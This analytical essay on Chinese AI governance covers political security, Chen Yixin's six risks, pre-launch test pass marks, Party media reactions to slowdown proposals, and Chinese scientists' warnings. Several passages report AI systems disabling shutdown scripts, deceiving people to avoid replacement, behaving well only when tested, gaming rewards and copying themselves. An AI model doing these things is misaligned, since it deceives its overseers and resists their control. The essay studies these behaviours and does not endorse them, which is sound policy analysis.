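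The strongest evidence against the sceptical view that these documents only aim to sound responsible is that the text changes as AI does. The 2026 text does not just repeat the 2025 scenario. It adds specific failures, some of them recent, and says they threaten people's ability to interrupt a model and the reliability of the tests themselves. Acknowledging that tests may be unreliable is awkward for a system that depends on testing models before launch, so that point is unlikely to have been included just for appearances.

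In Shanghai, Xi distinguished between inherent and secondary risks, which match two of the framework's categories that TC260 was using by 2025. His speechwriters may have taken the terms from TC260, or both may have drawn on the same advisers. Either way, the committee isn't simply repeating what leaders say.

So far, the passages on loss of control have mainly influenced rules on ordinary agents that exceed their permissions. The May 2026 rules cover that case, and Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees the measures introduced that summer as a move from broad principles to operational rules. For an AI that escapes and gathers power, China has set out a scenario, a principle and a call for more research, but it apparently has no test that developers must pass.

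Courts could change this before regulators do. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which providers of generative AI services are liable only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to its users. A judge deciding what a careful developer would have done could consult TC260's list of known misbehaviour, although it is not binding. A company whose model disabled its own shutdown script would then find it hard to argue that this was unforeseeable.

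## AI as a threat to Party rule

Political security (政治安全) means the safety of Party rule, the socialist system and official ideology, and it comes first in official thinking about national security. By this definition, a chatbot that persuades people that the Party should share power endangers national security, even if it works properly and hurts nobody.

### Why political security comes first

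In 2014, Xi Jinping named the people's security as the purpose of national security and political security as its foundation. Party theorists argue that only the Party can hold the country together, so the army, economy and borders would all be at risk if the Party fell. Their favourite example is the Soviet Union, which collapsed despite having thousands of nuclear weapons. They put much of the blame on Soviet leaders for abandoning the official ideology.

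The argument's weak point is that it equates the Party's survival with the country's. Taiwan and South Korea both moved from authoritarian rule to competitive elections without collapsing. But officials can follow the argument's order of priorities without finding it convincing.

Party leaders treated computers as a political security issue before they extended that concern to AI. An official outline of Xi's thinking on cyber power, translated by CSIS, quotes him listing politics first among the fields that cybersecurity affects, ahead of the economy and the military. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) describes a May 2023 Party security meeting, chaired by Xi, that called in one phrase for efforts to "safeguard political security" and to govern AI better. On the same day, hundreds of scientists and executives,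 most of them Western, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

The Ministry of State Security took longer to put politics at the top of its list of AI dangers. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a law firm's summary of an article the ministry published that November, lists data theft first, followed by cyberattack, the economy and the military. It places any political danger under "other risks", but three years later the minister began with political danger.

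### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin's essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the Cyberspace Administration's journal. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, gives its title as 《全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展》, roughly "Build a comprehensive security barrier for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development". A Chinese financial site quoted Chen's six risks the next day.

| Risk, in Chen's order | His examples | Who or what does the harm |
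|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up antagonism | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyberattack | Models that find software flaws in bulk and link them into an attack | Some countries and organisations |
| Spying and leaks | AI-assisted data gathering; Chinese users who give sensitive material to foreign AI; insecure open-source agents | Foreign spies, careless users, flawed tools |
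| Unequal technological development | Export blacklists, technology controls, closed-source products | Countries that lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible | The technology itself, and laws that lag behind it |
| Warfare | AI that identified targets and assisted decisions in the US-Israeli conflict with Iran | Armed forces with better algorithms |

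People cause the harm in nearly every row. The main exception is the fifth row, where Chen worries about bias, privacy and responsibility, much as a European regulator might.

Chen doesn't define "hostile forces" (敌对势力), a Party term that officials have long used for foreign governments and organisations they accuse of wanting to overthrow the Party, for exiled dissidents and separatists, and for anyone in China they think is helping these groups. Chen accuses these forces of waging "opinion warfare" (舆论战) and "cognitive warfare" (认知战) against China. Opinion warfare is a fight over what people say in public, while cognitive warfare aims to change how they perceive and judge events, so that they reach the attacker's conclusions and believe them to be their own.

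AI makes both easier. A simple filter can catch ten thousand copies of one post, but censors will find it much harder to catch ten thousand posts that make the same point in different words and appear to come from different people. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a partial translation of the essay with an introduction, describes such mass-produced but varied argument as a possible threat to the Party's leadership. China also has a very large audience for it. Chen counts more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026, and daily use of over 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

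Democracies worry about the same techniques, especially before elections, but differ from China in what they count as an attack. A fake video of a central banker announcing bank closures is a threat under any government. If a citizen uses a chatbot to summarise a true report about a corrupt official and posts the result, most governments would see no security problem, but a Chinese official could call it a political rumour spread with ulterior motives. Chen's wording covers both cases.

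The news site InternetUA concludes from the essay that Beijing worries most about opinion and cognitive warfare. The order of the list and Party doctrine both support that reading. But a state security minister would be likely to list those threats first, so the list is better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of the whole leadership's.

### What he wrote about American models

Chen cites two American products, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyberattack and defence have entered a new stage in which attackers find vulnerabilities on an industrial scale and both sides automate their work and pit their AI systems against each other. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) points out that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China.

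Western governments share this fear. According to Martin, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June that advanced models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software vulnerabilities have since reached record levels, but nobody has yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

Chen doesn't mention China's own hackers. A few days before his essay, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for vulnerabilities and had found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students can do this, the danger Chen describes can also come from inside China.

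### Whether he mentions AI escaping control

None of Chen's six risks is an AI escaping human control. The third comes closest, warning that outsiders could take over the device permissions of OpenClaw agents, nicknamed "lobsters" in China. The owner would then lose control to another person. The second risk includes fully automated attacks, but the countries and organisations behind them still choose the targets.

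The essay also opens with a long section on Xi's guidance, and *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), published in the French review Le Grand Continent, notes that Chen repeats language from Xi's Shanghai speech. He may well have taken the phrase about keeping AI under human control from that speech. That would show loyalty to the speech, but Chen still left the danger out of his own list.

Four days later, the state news service carried an item headlined *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (中新网, 2026), which reported details from his ministry about AI that had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum". The headline presents the AI as the culprit, although a person may have set it to work. Either way, the ministry was willing to publicise something much closer to loss of control than anything in the minister's list.

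### His remedies

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants government departments to coordinate better and carry out stronger security reviews. He also wants a new supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, specific laws on the development, use and oversight of AI, more research into chips and basic software, and fair and open international rules.

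Most of these proposals follow from his list. Chinese chips would make export controls less damaging, and security reviews could keep officials from typing secrets into foreign chatbots. The proposed platform matters most for other dangers. A system built to spot networks of fake accounts could in principle be adapted to detect AI agents that copy themselves or break into servers, but only if someone decides to use it for that.

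### Values in the algorithm, and a test before launch

Chen's first risk requires an enemy, but Zhao Weidong, the Beijing propaganda official who called for "value guidance over algorithms" in *Study Times*, addressed a problem that can arise without one. A video app that ranks clips by how long people watch them may place a Party lecture far below entertainment, even though the ranking has no political purpose. Zhao's approach requires officials to promote approved content as well as delete forbidden content.

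Regulators already apply a similar idea to chatbots. The 2025 standard behind the pre-launch assessment sets figures for both training data and answers:

- A developer can't use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.
- Inspectors then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The developer draws test questions from its own bank, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable.
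- The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

The last figure stops a company from passing by having its chatbot refuse every sensitive question, because some of the questions the chatbot should answer concern China's political system, history and national heroes.

This is partly an ideological test. The standard classes eight of its 31 risks as violations of "core socialist values". These start with inciting people to overthrow the state, but also include promoting terrorism and spreading pornography.

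### "Control against speed"

These priorities have led some foreign analysts to think that China and the United States are having different debates about AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a September 2026 essay from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans weigh safety against speed, while the Chinese weigh control against speed. On this view, among those who want to slow down, Americans fear what AI may do to people and Chinese officials fear what it may do to the Party.

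The Cyberspace Administration gave up some control over information in its 2023 AI rules so that the industry could keep developing. In April it proposed requiring companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large model could do. The final rules, issued three months later, required only that companies take effective measures to improve the data. They also exempted systems that don't serve the Chinese public.

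Le Grand Continent also concludes that the Party worries mostly about keeping political control. It contrasts American executives, who were then publicly calling for slower development, with Chinese executives and leaders, who had stayed discreet. An article in Lawfare adds that AI seems to meet less resistance in China than in the United States, which would leave Chinese officials under less public pressure to slow down for safety.

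But there is a lot of evidence on the other side. Two days after Xi's Shanghai speech, Xinhua published a commentary that compared AI to a horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua warned against technology that gets out of control and turns against human welfare, and insisted that making AI trustworthy doesn't mean putting it in shackles. This is an argument about safety and speed, even though Xinhua denies that the two conflict. Later that month, the state magazine Beijing Review introduced *Who's watching the machines?* (2026) by saying that AI can already act on its own.

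The clearest counterexample is a signed article in *People's Daily* on 1 December 2026 by Zhang Hongshi, head and Party secretary of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang lists "system loss of control" among the risks of AI and calls for adversarial testing, better detection of abnormal behaviour, and audits of high-risk systems with a human ready to take over. He does not mention political security. The article carries limited authority because its author is a provincial scholar writing under his own name, but the Party's main newspaper published it and *Qiushi*'s website reprinted it.

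In July 2024, the Central Committee issued a document that called for AI oversight in its section on public security and public safety. An expert interviewed by China Media Project thought this was the first time such a high-level document had directly referred to AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than content. The expert also believed that the leadership no longer saw AI mainly as a matter of managing public opinion. The state's governance framework now also covers models that resist shutdown.

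Chen doesn't fit the thesis well, because he doesn't present slower progress as necessary for control. According to Cowhig's translation, he describes innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the baseline, and he wants faster progress on chips. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) ties Beijing's safety concerns to geopolitical competition and technological progress, and American officials think about safety in much the same context.

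The contrast also oversimplifies the American side. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he considered ideological bias. He has far less power over private chatbots than the Party does, but Americans argue about the politics of AI as well as its safety.

The thesis describes China's binding rules and its security ministry fairly well, but it doesn't fit the state's technical guidance or much of what the Party press prints. The word "debate" also overstates how open the discussion is. A Chinese scholar can publish a warning about runaway AI, but could hardly publish an article arguing that the Party should censor chatbots less to develop them faster. Outsiders mostly see that trade-off between censorship and development when a regulator softens a draft rule.

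### Does political control help with dangerous systems?

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) puts Beijing ahead of other governments in writing rules for algorithms and chatbots. Because of those rules, Chinese regulators know which companies offer chatbots to the public and can refuse a launch, and companies are used to submitting test results. Most other governments would need a new law, a new agency and the political strength to overcome industry opposition before they could do the same. China developed these powers for censorship, but regulators could also use them for other purposes.

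Leaders who distrust anything that acts at scale without their permission may also need less persuading that runaway AI is a danger than leaders who trust the market.

The filing rules don't cover every system that matters. A model that writes code inside a company or runs experiments for a laboratory may fall outside them because the public never uses it, yet it could be far more dangerous than a chatbot.

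The pass marks also suit political content better than dangerous knowledge. A chatbot that refuses 95% of requests for help with a nerve agent would pass, yet someone who tries 20 phrasings would have a 64% chance of getting an answer if each attempt is independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A censor can tolerate a few bad answers about history because each does little harm, but one good answer about a nerve agent could lead to thousands of deaths. The data check has the same weakness. If a collection of a million documents contains a single nerve agent recipe, a random sample of 4,000 has a 0.4% chance of including it, and the collection would pass even if the sample did include it.

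A regulator could fix this by requiring much higher pass marks for the few questions where a single failure could be disastrous. But question lists are of little use against a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

The competition for engineers' attention is harder to fix. Companies have to keep up with new political sensitivities and employ people to read the answers. The engineers who do this well could also look for deception or sabotage. If a wrong answer about Taiwan can keep a product off the market but a missed sign of deception can't, a sensible manager will assign them to political content. The defence of this work is that it teaches transferable skills, because getting a chatbot to insult the Party and getting it to explain a pathogen both require getting around its safeguards.

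The most serious objection is that people may hide AI accidents. If an AI agent at a provincial power company ignored an order to stop, the company might fear for its licence and local officials for their careers. An employee who posted about it online would risk being accused of spreading rumours. Everyone close to the accident would have a reason to keep quiet, so engineers elsewhere wouldn't learn that their own agents might do the same. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang after he warned colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be COVID-19. The security scholars Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, quoted by the Associated Press, wrote in 2023 that "Beijing's crisis mismanagement" was on a collision course with the dangers of AI.

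Defenders of the Chinese system can answer that central leaders need to know about such failures even if local officials want to hide them. Chen's monitoring platform could bypass those officials by collecting reports directly. The authorities also withdrew Li's reprimand within months, and the ministry's "underground forum" disclosure shows that security officials sometimes publicise AI incidents. American companies also have reasons to stay silent, including the risk of lawsuits and falling share prices.

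These replies show that Beijing could find out about an incident, but other developers also need to know quickly. In the United States, a journalist, a court or a rival may make the information public against a company's wishes. In China, officials decide whether to release it, and they also have to protect the Party's reputation. They are likely to publicize an incident they can blame on foreigners or criminals, but to hesitate if it involves a system the state approved.

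## How Party media treat calls to slow AI down

In 2026 Party media respectfully covered a call to slow AI down from Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but attacked one from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a plot against China. Both men warned that people could lose control of AI, so something other than the danger must explain the difference in coverage.

### Zeng Yi's case for going slower

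People's Daily printed Zeng's interview in Chinese on 9 January 2026, and China Daily published a shortened English translation, "Better slow than sorry", on 12 February. The interviewer, Peng Fei, opened with an international statement from October 2025 that called for a pause on superintelligence, and asked why so many well-known people had signed it.

Zeng replied that artificial general intelligence would still be a tool, but a superintelligence would come close to being alive. Peng objected that after every earlier technological revolution, people had eventually learned to keep the benefits and avoid the harm. Zeng thought the comparison failed because no earlier tool could have had its own understanding of the world or outthought its makers. Zeng's view is hard to reconcile with Wen Ping's claim in *Qiushi* six months later that AI remains embodied human labour.

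Zeng mainly fears that a superintelligence's goals will differ slightly from human values, and that its abilities will turn the small difference into a catastrophe. He doubts that today's method of training models on human feedback would prevent this. He therefore prefers to "slow down a bit" and make safety solid first, and he wants an international body with real power to coordinate the rules. He doesn't say how much to slow down, for how long, or who would check, which makes his proposal easy for a Party newspaper to print.

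China Daily's English version drops a passage in which Zeng describes models that deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid their misconduct when they noticed they were being tested. It also changes who has the duty to prevent reckless development. In Chinese, Zeng puts that duty especially on "developed countries" with advanced technology, and Peng complains that some developed countries are flooring the accelerator. China calls itself a developing country, so the original is aimed mostly at the United States. The English version refers to "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China.

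### Xue Lan on a pause

People's Daily returned to the subject at the end of July in an interview with Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The newsletter Pekingnology translated the interview. Xue sorts AI's dangers into misuse, loss of control and social disruption. He calls loss of control "the most concerning one" and thinks it has already begun to appear.

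Xue himself raised the idea of a pause, saying that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button" because the most advanced models may already be dangerous. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he didn't answer directly, but said people must avoid the stage where an AI keeps improving itself without human engineers and nobody knows how capable it might become. Avoiding that stage would mean limiting one kind of research, which is narrower than a general slowdown but easier to define.

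Xue also explained why it may be hard to persuade people in China to slow down. Europeans and Americans lived through the painful early years of past industrial revolutions, he said, but the technology was already mature when it reached China. The interviewer suggested that China's collective memory is one of falling behind, and Xue agreed that people fear this.

### The response to Amodei

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, although progress would "still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours.

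The essay also asked Washington to slow China's AI progress. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), it called for a ban on selling powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports that Amodei thought such measures could "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would eventually require China's cooperation.

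*Global Times* replied the next day with a commentary accusing America's "tech right" of promoting a Cold War script. Reuters called it an editorial, but the paper circulated it on WeChat, where the restrictions are looser. The full Chinese text accepts that AI has brought "a crisis of technological loss of control" and calls this a problem for all humanity. It objects to the order of events in Amodei's plan, in which America first stifles China's technology and then negotiates a joint slowdown from a stronger position. It adds that the plan would fail anyway, because China supplies too much of the world's AI for anyone to exclude it, and that splitting the industry in two would make loss of control more likely.

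Hu Xijin, a former editor of the paper, went further, writing that American AI already shows signs of betraying humanity and blaming this on how America develops it. He compares American AI to an overgrown brain without a body, bored and looking for trouble, and says Chinese AI has factories, power grids and hospitals to keep it busy. He offers no evidence that useful work makes a model safer, but the comparison lets him accept the danger while treating it as an American problem.

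The Chinese Foreign Ministry was more careful than the headlines suggested. According to the ministry's transcript of its 14 September 2026 press conference, Reuters asked in a single question about the slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. He didn't say which part of the question he was answering. *Global Times* reported in one article that he was responding to the slowdown, and in another that he was responding to the claim about China.

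When Bloomberg asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to clarify, the ministry's written reply of 15 September no longer mentioned fear-mongering. Guo wrote that because AI is developing at "an incredible speed", countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop it from getting out of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) led with another part of the reply, that no single country or enterprise can find effective solutions alone. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao 2026) slightly overstates the ministry's position, because Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. He may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel shortly before Xi's September summit with Trump.

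Together, these texts argue that a slowdown would lock in America's lead, deny development to poorer countries, and enrich the companies that propose it.

### Would a slowdown lock in America's lead?

That depends on who slows down. Suppose American models score 100 on some scale and gain 12 points a year, while Chinese models score 90 and gain 16.

| Policy | American gain per year | Chinese gain per year | Result |
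|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 | 16 | China catches up in 2.5 years |
| Both halve their pace | 6 | 8 | China catches up in 5 years |
| Only America halves its pace | 6 | 16 | China catches up in 1 year |
| America halves its pace and chip controls cut China's gains to 4 | 6 | 4 | America's lead grows from 10 points to 18 in 4 years |

The Chinese objection is strongest against the last policy, which is close to what Amodei proposed. He expected the controls to widen the lead, so "lock in" if anything understates the effect. The objection also has some force against an equal slowdown, because a country that is catching up loses time, but it has none if only the United States slows down.

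The commentary's further claim, that all this serves Washington's hegemony, is weaker. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that on 14 September President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down, saying that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. If a slowdown were Washington's plan for staying ahead, he would have had good reason to support it.

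*Global Times* responded two days later with *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quotes Chinese experts who say that both American camps want to contain China and differ only over how. Many Americans in both camps do want to stay ahead of China. But if supporting a slowdown and opposing one are both treated as containment, no American position on AI's pace could be evidence against the experts' theory.

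This argument also predates September. In July, Global Times' *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026) accused Americans of treating advanced AI as a weapon that only they may hold. Amodei's essay was an unusually good example for the newspaper because it contained both a warning about safety and a wish to widen the lead.

### Would it deny development to poorer countries?

The September articles mostly imply this point, which officials had made more directly at other times. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference on 10 September, Guo answered a question about an American project in Panama to trace the origin of AI equipment by saying that "exclusive groupings" harm technological progress in Latin America and the rest of the Global South. He also called for "open and inclusive" AI in nearly the same words he used about Amodei four days later, which suggests that much of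 the later answer was stock wording.

The fullest version is a July commentary by Hu Dingkun in Science and Technology Daily. He accused the United States of using "safety" to keep other countries away from its best models and so create a "technology gap". His main example was from June, when the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models and for a time barred all foreign institutions and nationals from using them. He contrasted this with Chinese models that anyone can download, and cited a report that African developers use them to build models in local languages.

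But limiting who may use a model is different from limiting how fast companies build the next one. A farmers' cooperative in Ethiopia that runs a free Chinese model in Amharic could keep using it even if every leading laboratory stopped training larger systems tomorrow. Xue's interview supports this. He thinks perhaps only China and the United States can afford to build the largest models, and that other countries have more to gain from applying AI across their industries. Slower development of new models would even give those countries time to catch up in using existing ones.

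The better version of the argument is that a slowdown would delay cures. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people would die because of a year's delay, many of them in poor countries. A slowdown that also banned free downloads of AI models would do more damage. *Global Times* quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accuses Amodei of wanting to "stop open source". That would be a good reason to oppose such a ban, but a slowdown doesn't require one.

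### Do the companies gain by it?

*Global Times* focuses mostly on this point and has a fair amount of evidence for it. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and that the essay appeared a day after those plans became public. The company had also committed to buying more than $100 billion of computing from Amazon over ten years, and to several other large deals. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the newspaper that tests and audits would burden small companies more than the leaders, who can afford them.

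Some American critics agree. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. But he accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, which is half of Amodei's argument.

Part of the case is flawed, however. *Global Times* treats OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra as proof that the company is insincere, but the release came in early September, before Altman endorsed a slowdown. The point about audits applies equally to China's pre-launch tests. Companies can also profit from opposing a slowdown. In June, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) described an American group, linked to a political fund backed by big technology investors, that promoted AI and stoked fear of China. If money lies behind calls both to speed up and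 to slow down, readers can't use it to judge which side is right.

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, told *Global Times* that cheap Chinese models threaten Anthropic's business. China has interests here as well, because a slowdown could threaten the business of the Chinese companies that make those models.

A warning can be true even if the company issuing it stands to gain. On the day the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering, TC260, a Chinese standards committee with no shares to sell, published a framework describing models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts.

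Sincerity is easier to test by watching what the companies do. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted in Qi's article that "no company will actually slow down". In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. This is slight evidence against Ma's prediction, since voluntary steps can require little sacrifice. It would be much better evidence if a company held back a finished model it could have sold.

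### Who defines the danger

Dong Ting of Tsinghua had made a more sophisticated version of the charge a year earlier in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), a *China Daily* article that the university republished. Dong asks why countries sign declarations and then go back to competing if AI threatens everyone's survival, and answers that defining the risk has become part of the competition. Anyone can measure a nuclear weapon's blast yield, but nobody can prove whether the worst danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover, so each player can choose the definition that suits it. In Dong's account, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it, and companies favour the safety tests they do best on.

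Dong's argument is fairer than that of *Global Times* because it also covers China. Dong writes that calling AI safety a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong also says real safeguards remain necessary however people define the risk. Dong would let different systems of governance compete rather than seek one global agreement.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it once was in one respect. Researchers can now count how often a model tampers with its shutdown script, and American and Chinese observers would get the same count, though they may still disagree about how much it matters. Competing systems of governance are also a poor answer to a danger that crosses borders, since one country's failed experiment could harm all the others.

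Huang Jingyang, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, applied a similar idea to Amodei in an October interview with the magazine 文化纵横 (*Beijing Cultural Review*). He thinks Amodei and Altman have always believed AI is dangerous, and so concluded that skilled and virtuous people like themselves should master it first. He guesses that something in recent training runs alarmed them. On this account, Amodei can be completely sincere and still be claiming power for his company. This explanation seems more plausible than a marketing trick, and is more worrying for anyone outside the company.

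### Why the two calls got different treatment

A change in the Party's line between January and September is probably the weakest explanation, though it is the simplest. The complaint about American dominance appeared before September, and the warnings about loss of control continued afterwards in the new framework, the ministry's reply to Bloomberg and Zhang Hongshi's December article in *People's Daily*. However, Zhang's remedies are tests and audits, so the Party may still have hardened its line on slowing down in particular.

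The intended audience explains less than one might expect. The English version of Zeng's interview was milder than the Chinese version, which included the passage about deceptive models. If warnings about AI were mainly meant to reassure foreigners, the English version should have been the more alarming one. *Global Times* attacked Amodei in both languages. The two papers' difference in rank matters, but it explains tone better than substance.

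The reception of a call to slow AI down clearly depends on who makes it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) describes how Chinese engineers who once felt close to their American colleagues came to see Anthropic as an enemy. In September, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and his post went viral. Zhang also finds that political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a coordinated plot and overlook how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and how bitterly they disagree. Foreign origin alone isn't the problem, though, because *People's Daily* treated the international statement of October 2025 with respect.

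Party media probably treated Zeng's and Amodei's proposals differently because of who would have to slow down. Zeng asked developed countries to be careful with a technology that nobody has built. Amodei asked for limits on models that Chinese companies are selling now, and for controls that would slow China more than America. A Chinese editor could safely welcome Zeng's proposal, but would have needed courage to print a defence of Amodei's.

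These two cases can't settle the matter, since the speaker and the terms changed together. Others could:

| Test case | If the speaker decides | If the terms decide | If the line changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei drops the controls on China and proposes equal limits | Still hostile | Much milder | Still hostile |
| A respected Chinese scientist asks Chinese laboratories to slow down too | Respectful | Cool, or no coverage | Cool, or no coverage |
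| A Chinese scholar repeats Zeng's appeal to developed countries | Respectful | Respectful | No coverage |

The last case is the easiest to look for, because *People's Daily* publishes every day and one such article would be enough to cast doubt on whether the line had changed. A researcher could isolate the effect of the audience by comparing how *People's Daily* and *Global Times* cover the same proposal in the same week, in Chinese and in English. The second case would reveal the most, since a Party newspaper that printed it would be accepting that safety might require China to give something up.

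## What Chinese technical experts say about extreme risk

Some of China's most senior computer scientists have warned that AI could kill people on a vast scale or permanently escape human control. Others in the field think such AI is a long way off, or worry more about who will own it.

Chinese experts' public statements about extreme risk are hard to interpret, because the experts rarely contradict Party guidelines openly and officials sometimes tell them what to say. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, says that experts have a good deal of freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a view. It also says that their warnings are probably not a show for foreigners, since most come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences. Some experts may speak up partly to look like far-sighted technologists, especially if they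 took up the subject recently and have little to say about it.

### Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin

Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, while working in the United States, and moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Zhang Yaqin was president of the internet company Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

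Their fullest account of the danger is *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science* that they wrote with Xue Lan and more than twenty others, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It describes two ways well-meaning developers could build a system with the wrong goals. First, the reward they use in training may not capture what they want, so the system learns to earn the reward without doing what they intended. For example, an agent that earns points for closing customer complaints might close them without answering them. Second, training can't cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in the laboratory may pursue a different goal in a new setting.

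A capable system with the wrong goals could win people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy itself across the world's servers. It might not need to, because companies and armies may give it important roles for efficiency. The worst outcome described in the paper is "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

Yao, Zhang and their co-authors want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They would also have developers give regulators a "safety case", as aircraft makers do, with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Strict rules would take effect automatically once AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed. This is a clever way to get agreement from people who expect different rates of progress, but it depends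 on measuring abilities well. They concede that current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out.

Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management posted a Chinese translation a week after publication. The translation omits the English text's recommendations that regulators require whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The translators also cut other phrases nearby, so they may only have been condensing, but these two measures would do the most to reveal hidden accidents.

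There are too many authors to tell which arguments are Yao's or Zhang's own. Yao's solo remarks are often more optimistic. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, according to China Newsweek, he said that people and AI would stop being "user and tool" and become members of one team. His only warning in that article was that AI would keep raising the standard for publishable research. But he was speaking at forums on science and education, and at the same conference two years earlier he had argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety.

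### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023 Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Most participants sign a joint statement at the end of each meeting.

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | A third of AI research budgets for safety; registration of the most capable models |
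| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Institutions to prepare for AI emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Evidence of safety from developers before release; red lines that countries can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse |

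Besides the two founders, the Chinese signatories include Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, who signed in Beijing. Xue Lan and the investor Zhang Hongjiang signed in Venice, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The first four statements were largely about AI that people can't control. In London the scientists focused on people who use AI as a weapon. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories argued that AI allows more people to do serious harm and increases the harm each can do. They predicted that within a year small groups or lone individuals would have some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They said that in two years leading models had gone from well below the level of PhD experts to above it at writing laboratory protocols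 and troubleshooting experiments.

By September, part of the prediction looked sound, since the group that had used Claude to find previously unknown software flaws included two undergraduates. But finding a flaw is easier than shutting down a hospital or a power grid.

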